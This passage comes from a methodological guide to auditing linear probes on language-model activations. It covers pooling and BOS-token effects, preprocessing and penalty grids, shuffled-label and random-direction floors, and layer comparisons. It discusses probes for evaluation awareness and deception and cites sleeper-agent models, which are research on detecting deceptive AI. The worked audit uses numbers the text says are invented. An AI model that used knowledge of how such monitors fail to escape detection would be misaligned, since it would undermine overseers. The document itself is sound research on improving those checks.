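The next test is a probe on the first token's vector alone. In a model with a BOS token, any score other than 0.5 points to an error in the pipeline. In a model without one, such as Qwen, a higher score means the opening word predicts the label, perhaps because one class consists mostly of questions. A score of 0.5 doesn't rule out an effect of the first token on a pooled vector, because the token's weight in the average is 1/T, which varies with the text's length T.

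### With and without the extreme tokens

The third test fits the same probe twice, once on all tokens and once with the extreme tokens masked in both training and test data. If the score stays the same, those tokens don't matter for this result. If it falls, that suggests the probe was using information they added to the average, usually about length or punctuation. If it rises, that suggests they were obscuring the signal.

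Masking tokens in stages helps show which ones affect a probe's result. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared pooling rules for difference-of-means probes in 20 domains. Using the last token gave a mean AUROC of 0.952. Averaging all tokens gave 0.853 and did no better than the paper's null baseline in 9 domains. Averaging only the response tokens gave 0.932, so dropping the prompt recovered about four fifths of the loss. The prompt contains the first token but also a lot of ordinary text, and the comparison doesn't show which of them lowered the AUROC. A run that excluded only the first token would have shown this.

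*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares probes trained on raw activations, on activations scaled to unit length, and on the norm alone. The first two had nearly the same accuracy, and the norm-only probes were close to chance. If a norm-only probe scores well, the tokens' norms, and therefore the choice of mask, may be affecting the result.

### A grid of inputs and penalties

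The fourth test fits the probe on raw, centered, standardized and whitened activations, with a separate search for the best penalty each time. Reusing the penalty from the raw run would mix the effect of the penalty with the effect of the preprocessing. If the tuned scores agree within the noise, the preprocessing doesn't matter for this dataset. If standardizing helps a lot, a few large dimensions were probably dominating the raw fit. If whitening helps on held-out texts from the same dataset but not on texts from other datasets, the probe is probably using correlations that hold only in the original dataset.

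The search range for the regularization strength C needs checking too. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of models of brain recordings, chose C from seven values between 0.0001 and 100. Of 120 selected probes, 39 used the strongest penalty and 6 the weakest. The paper says a better value may lie outside the range. When that many fits are at an edge, it is better to widen the grid before comparing inputs.

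The grid should also record whether each fit converged, because stopping early acts like a penalty. *Refit the Probe* marks a whole set of results as failed if the probe at any layer does not converge. Refitting on several random splits is also useful, because rescaling can change how stable the probe direction is. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that directions became more stable with more examples under every kind of normalization, but by different amounts. Dividing each dimension by its largest absolute value gave less stable estimates of a model's sensitivity to a concept than using raw or standardized activations did.

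### Shuffled labels and random directions

The fifth test is to shuffle the training labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty and layer. Leaving out the choice of layer makes the control too easy to beat. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's medical answers were correct. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer reached up to 0.622. With real labels, the AUROC was 0.71 to 0.77, so the signal is still clear, but its margin over the control is smaller than its margin over 0.5.

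The paper concludes that the probe responds to correctness and not to spurious structure, but the shuffled-label test can't rule out the latter. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including text length, so a probe that relied entirely on length would also fall to chance. A score near 0.5 does rule out leakage between training and test data, and a probe flexible enough to score well by chance.

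The last test replaces the probe with random directions to show how well an arbitrary direction separates the classes. Their average AUROC is uninformative because a direction that scores 0.7 scores 0.3 when reversed, so the average over many random directions is 0.5 however easy the classes are to separate. The researcher should look at the spread of the scores instead, or count 0.3 as 0.7 before averaging. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) drew ten random directions per layer in six models, and the scores clustered tightly around 0.5 at every layer, so arbitrary directions separated the classes poorly there. In Anthropic's sleeper-agent models, by contrast, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

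*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* gives a formula for the floor. Let d′ be the distance between the class means along a direction, in units of the standard deviation within each class. For a typical random direction,

d′² ≈ (distance between the class means)² / (variance within classes, summed over all dimensions),

and the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that the classes differ only in length, that length alone gives an AUROC of 0.88, and that it affects only one direction of the pooled vectors. If this direction holds 97% of the variance, a typical random direction also scores about 0.88, because nearly everything it picks up is length. If the direction holds 1%, the floor is about 0.55. A high floor is therefore a sign that a dominant direction separates the classes, and masking or whitening should lower it. The formula is approximate.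 On real data it predicted 0.570, and the measured average was 0.599.

### Comparing layers and models

Many papers plot probe accuracy by layer, using the same penalty for every layer. A ridge penalty of strength λ shrinks a feature's weight to a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of its unpenalized value, where s is the feature's spread. Since s usually grows with depth, the same λ shrinks the weights much less in late layers.

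In the earlier example of two equally informative features with standard deviations of 1 and 100, a ridge probe with λ = 10 has an AUROC of about 0.78. If a later layer has the same two features at three times the scale, the AUROC is 0.83, and at ten times the scale it is 0.84. A plot of AUROC across these three layers would make the property seem to become easier to read, although the information is identical. The same can happen between models whose activations differ in scale.

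Standardizing the activations separately for each layer and model avoids this. Theodoridis and colleagues computed a separate mean and standard deviation for every combination of model, image set, object distance and layer.

*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) scales the penalty instead. It fits ridge probes at 37 points in Qwen3-4B to predict how often a letter occurs in a prompt, and at each point sets

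λ = λ_rel × (variance along PC1),

with λ_rel chosen from 34 values on validation data. The best choice was an extremely weak penalty, λ_rel = 10⁻⁷, after the first block. Removing the penalty altogether lowered the best accuracy from 0.671 to 0.633, while a stronger one stopped the probe from growing the large weights it needed to tell neighbouring counts apart.

The rule has a weakness when one direction holds most of the variance. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, found that one direction held 99.5% of the variance at layer 14 of Qwen3-0.6B and 13.4% at the last layer. The other 1,023 directions share the rest, so the largest variance is about 200,000 times their average at layer 14 but only about 160 times at the last layer. The same λ_rel would restrain an ordinary direction roughly 1,300 times more strongly at layer 14 than at the last layer. Wang's sample included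 every token, so masking the extreme ones first would probably shrink this gap greatly. Tuning the penalty separately at each layer is safer, with or without rescaling.

Large jumps in probe accuracy between layers usually appear even when the penalty is poorly chosen. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) refitted its probes on 45 datasets with the regularization parameter C set from 0.01 to 100. At every setting, accuracy rose by between 0.291 and 0.321 from layer 8 to layer 9 of one model. Differences of a few points between layers are much less reliable.

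Pooling can also change the curve. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes for reasoning errors in Qwen2.5-3B peaked at layer 27 with either pooling rule, scoring 0.991 with the last token and 0.986 with the mean. At layer 0, however, the last-token probe was near chance and the mean-pooled probe scored about 0.91. The paper suggests that the average gathers information from tokens after the error. But layer 0 seems to precede the first transformer block, where no token has yet received information from any other. If so, the average there is little more than a count of which tokens occur, and a word-count baseline might do almost as well as the probe.

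The "best layer" is often unstable. *Refit the Probe* points out that the choice is arbitrary when several layers tie for the highest score. *RAPTOR* (2026) handles this well by choosing the layer on validation data, breaking ties in favor of the earliest layer, and reporting the average test accuracy over all layers alongside the chosen layer's score.

### A study in which few probes cleared the floor

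*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* applies several of these tests to difference-of-means probes for evaluation awareness, which contrast prompts announcing a test with prompts describing ordinary use. Researchers score each probe by the largest distance between its AUROC and 0.5 across layers, and some have asked whether this score rises with model size.

The study used six versions of the test prompt and six of the ordinary-use prompt, all with identical task text, which gives 36 directions per model. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size was positive for 21 of the 36 directions and negative for 15. With one test prompt held fixed, changing only the wording of the ordinary-use prompt moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82.

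Preprocessing affected the score more than the items or the model did. Published descriptions of the method don't specify which layers count toward the maximum, whether the average includes BOS and whitespace tokens, whether long prompts are truncated, or how the prompt file marks the end of a line. Across 12 pipelines that all fit the descriptions, these choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, while the model accounted for 0.8% in the main design. Changing the newline convention alone reversed the sign of a headline result, so the code now checks that the prompts are identical byte for byte before scoring.

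The study built its main floor by keeping the prompts, pooling and choice of layers but randomly flipping the sign of each paired difference, so that the resulting direction had no consistent meaning. A second control used random directions that change gradually from layer to layer. Only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept, covering evaluation awareness and refusal, cleared their floor by two standard deviations. Whether a score cleared its floor by that much could also depend on the prompt format. Another group's published score for the smallest Qwen2.5 model was 0.211, which was 2.07 standard deviations above the floor of 0.148 obtained with one of the two formats in that group's code, but only 0.18 standard deviations above the floor of 0.206 obtained with the other.

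This doesn't show that the models can't tell tests from ordinary use. Word counts separated the two classes of the evaluation-awareness test set with an AUROC of 0.993, so almost any direction that responds to prompt format scores well, and a useful direction can't score much higher. The refusal scores were also near the maximum, which limits how large a difference could appear. The variance shares come mainly from four models in one family, though two other families showed the same broad pattern with different magnitudes. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) had reported a correlation of 0.600 between score and model size over 15 models, and correcting for the choice of the best layer lowered it only to 0.561. The stronger test with meaningless directions has not been run on those models.

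### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has 2,000 texts, half of them deceptive, and a model with a BOS token. She averages the residual stream at one layer over all tokens, fits a penalized logistic probe to the raw averages, and gets a held-out AUROC of 0.91. A reviewer asks for the six tests.

| Test | All tokens | First token masked |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, refitted | 0.91 | 0.74 |
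| Four kinds of input, penalty tuned for each | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.73 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Typical random direction | 0.86 | 0.55 |

The token count alone scores 0.88, and the first token alone scores 0.50.

The researcher may conclude that the score of 0.91 is not evidence that the activations encode deception. The first token carries no information about the text, yet masking it lowers the score by 0.17, so its contribution must come from its weight in the average, which depends on the text's length. The random directions support this, since almost any direction separates the classes until the first token is masked. Rescaling changes the score little. The shuffled labels rule out leakage but do not test whether the probe relies on length.

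She may not conclude that the content of the texts adds only 0.03, the difference between 0.91 and 0.88, because AUROCs don't add up that way. For normally distributed scores, an AUROC of 0.88 lies 1.175 standard deviations up the normal curve, and 0.74 lies 0.643 up. Two independent signals combine as

√(1.175² + 0.643²) = 1.340,

which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.91. The original score is what one would expect from length plus a separate signal worth 0.74.

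She also can't report 0.74 as the score for deception. An average that excludes the first token can still depend on length, for example because later tokens are computed from more context. The masked probe may not depend on length at all, or it may only be a weaker measure of length, and the table is consistent with both.

A length-matched test can show whether the masked probe's signal comes from text length. The researcher pairs each deceptive held-out text with an honest one of nearly the same length and scores the probe on the resulting 150 pairs. The AUROC should stay near 0.74 if the signal is independent of length and fall to 0.50 if the signal is only length. She gets 0.63, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.69, so length accounts for only part of the probe's original performance above chance.

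She can now report that this probe separates deceptive from honest texts of equal length with an AUROC of 0.63. She still can't say that the remaining signal is deception, since the deceptive texts may differ in topic or vocabulary. A word-count baseline on the matched texts would be the next check. She also can't conclude from the weak result that the model has no representation of deception, because she tested only one layer and one pooling rule. If deceptive texts are reliably longer wherever she plans to use the probe, length is a legitimate cue, but counting tokens would then detect them with less compute.

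### What a paper should state

- The exact tensor: the model version, the layer, and whether the vector comes before or after the final normalization. Some architectures need more detail. A block of Mamba, a model family without attention, returns its output and the incoming stream separately. According to *Refit the Probe*, saving only the stream gives a vector one block too early, which differs from the right one by about 31% in the middle of the model and over 90% at either end.
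- The input format: the prompt text and template, the newline convention, any truncation, and whether the tokenizer added a BOS token.
- The pooling rule, which tokens it leaves out, the cutoff for any mask, and how many tokens the mask removed from each class.
- Any centering, standardization, whitening or removal, in order, with the data used to estimate the statistics. Centering alone can reverse a result. When Wang trained a model with too high a learning rate, a common measure of how many directions the activations occupy fell in all three runs if he centered them first, and rose in two of the three if he didn't.
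- The penalty, with its formula (averaged or summed loss), the values tried, the value chosen, and whether the solver converged.
- How the researcher chose the layer, with the scores for all layers.
- The numerical precision of the pooling and of the probe. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), mean-pooled probes first appeared to perform near chance because the evaluation ran in bfloat16. The probe compared class scores in the thousands that differed by about 1, and neighbouring bfloat16 values of that size are 8 or more apart.
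- The length-only score, the floor from shuffled labels and random directions, and the scores with and without the extreme tokens.
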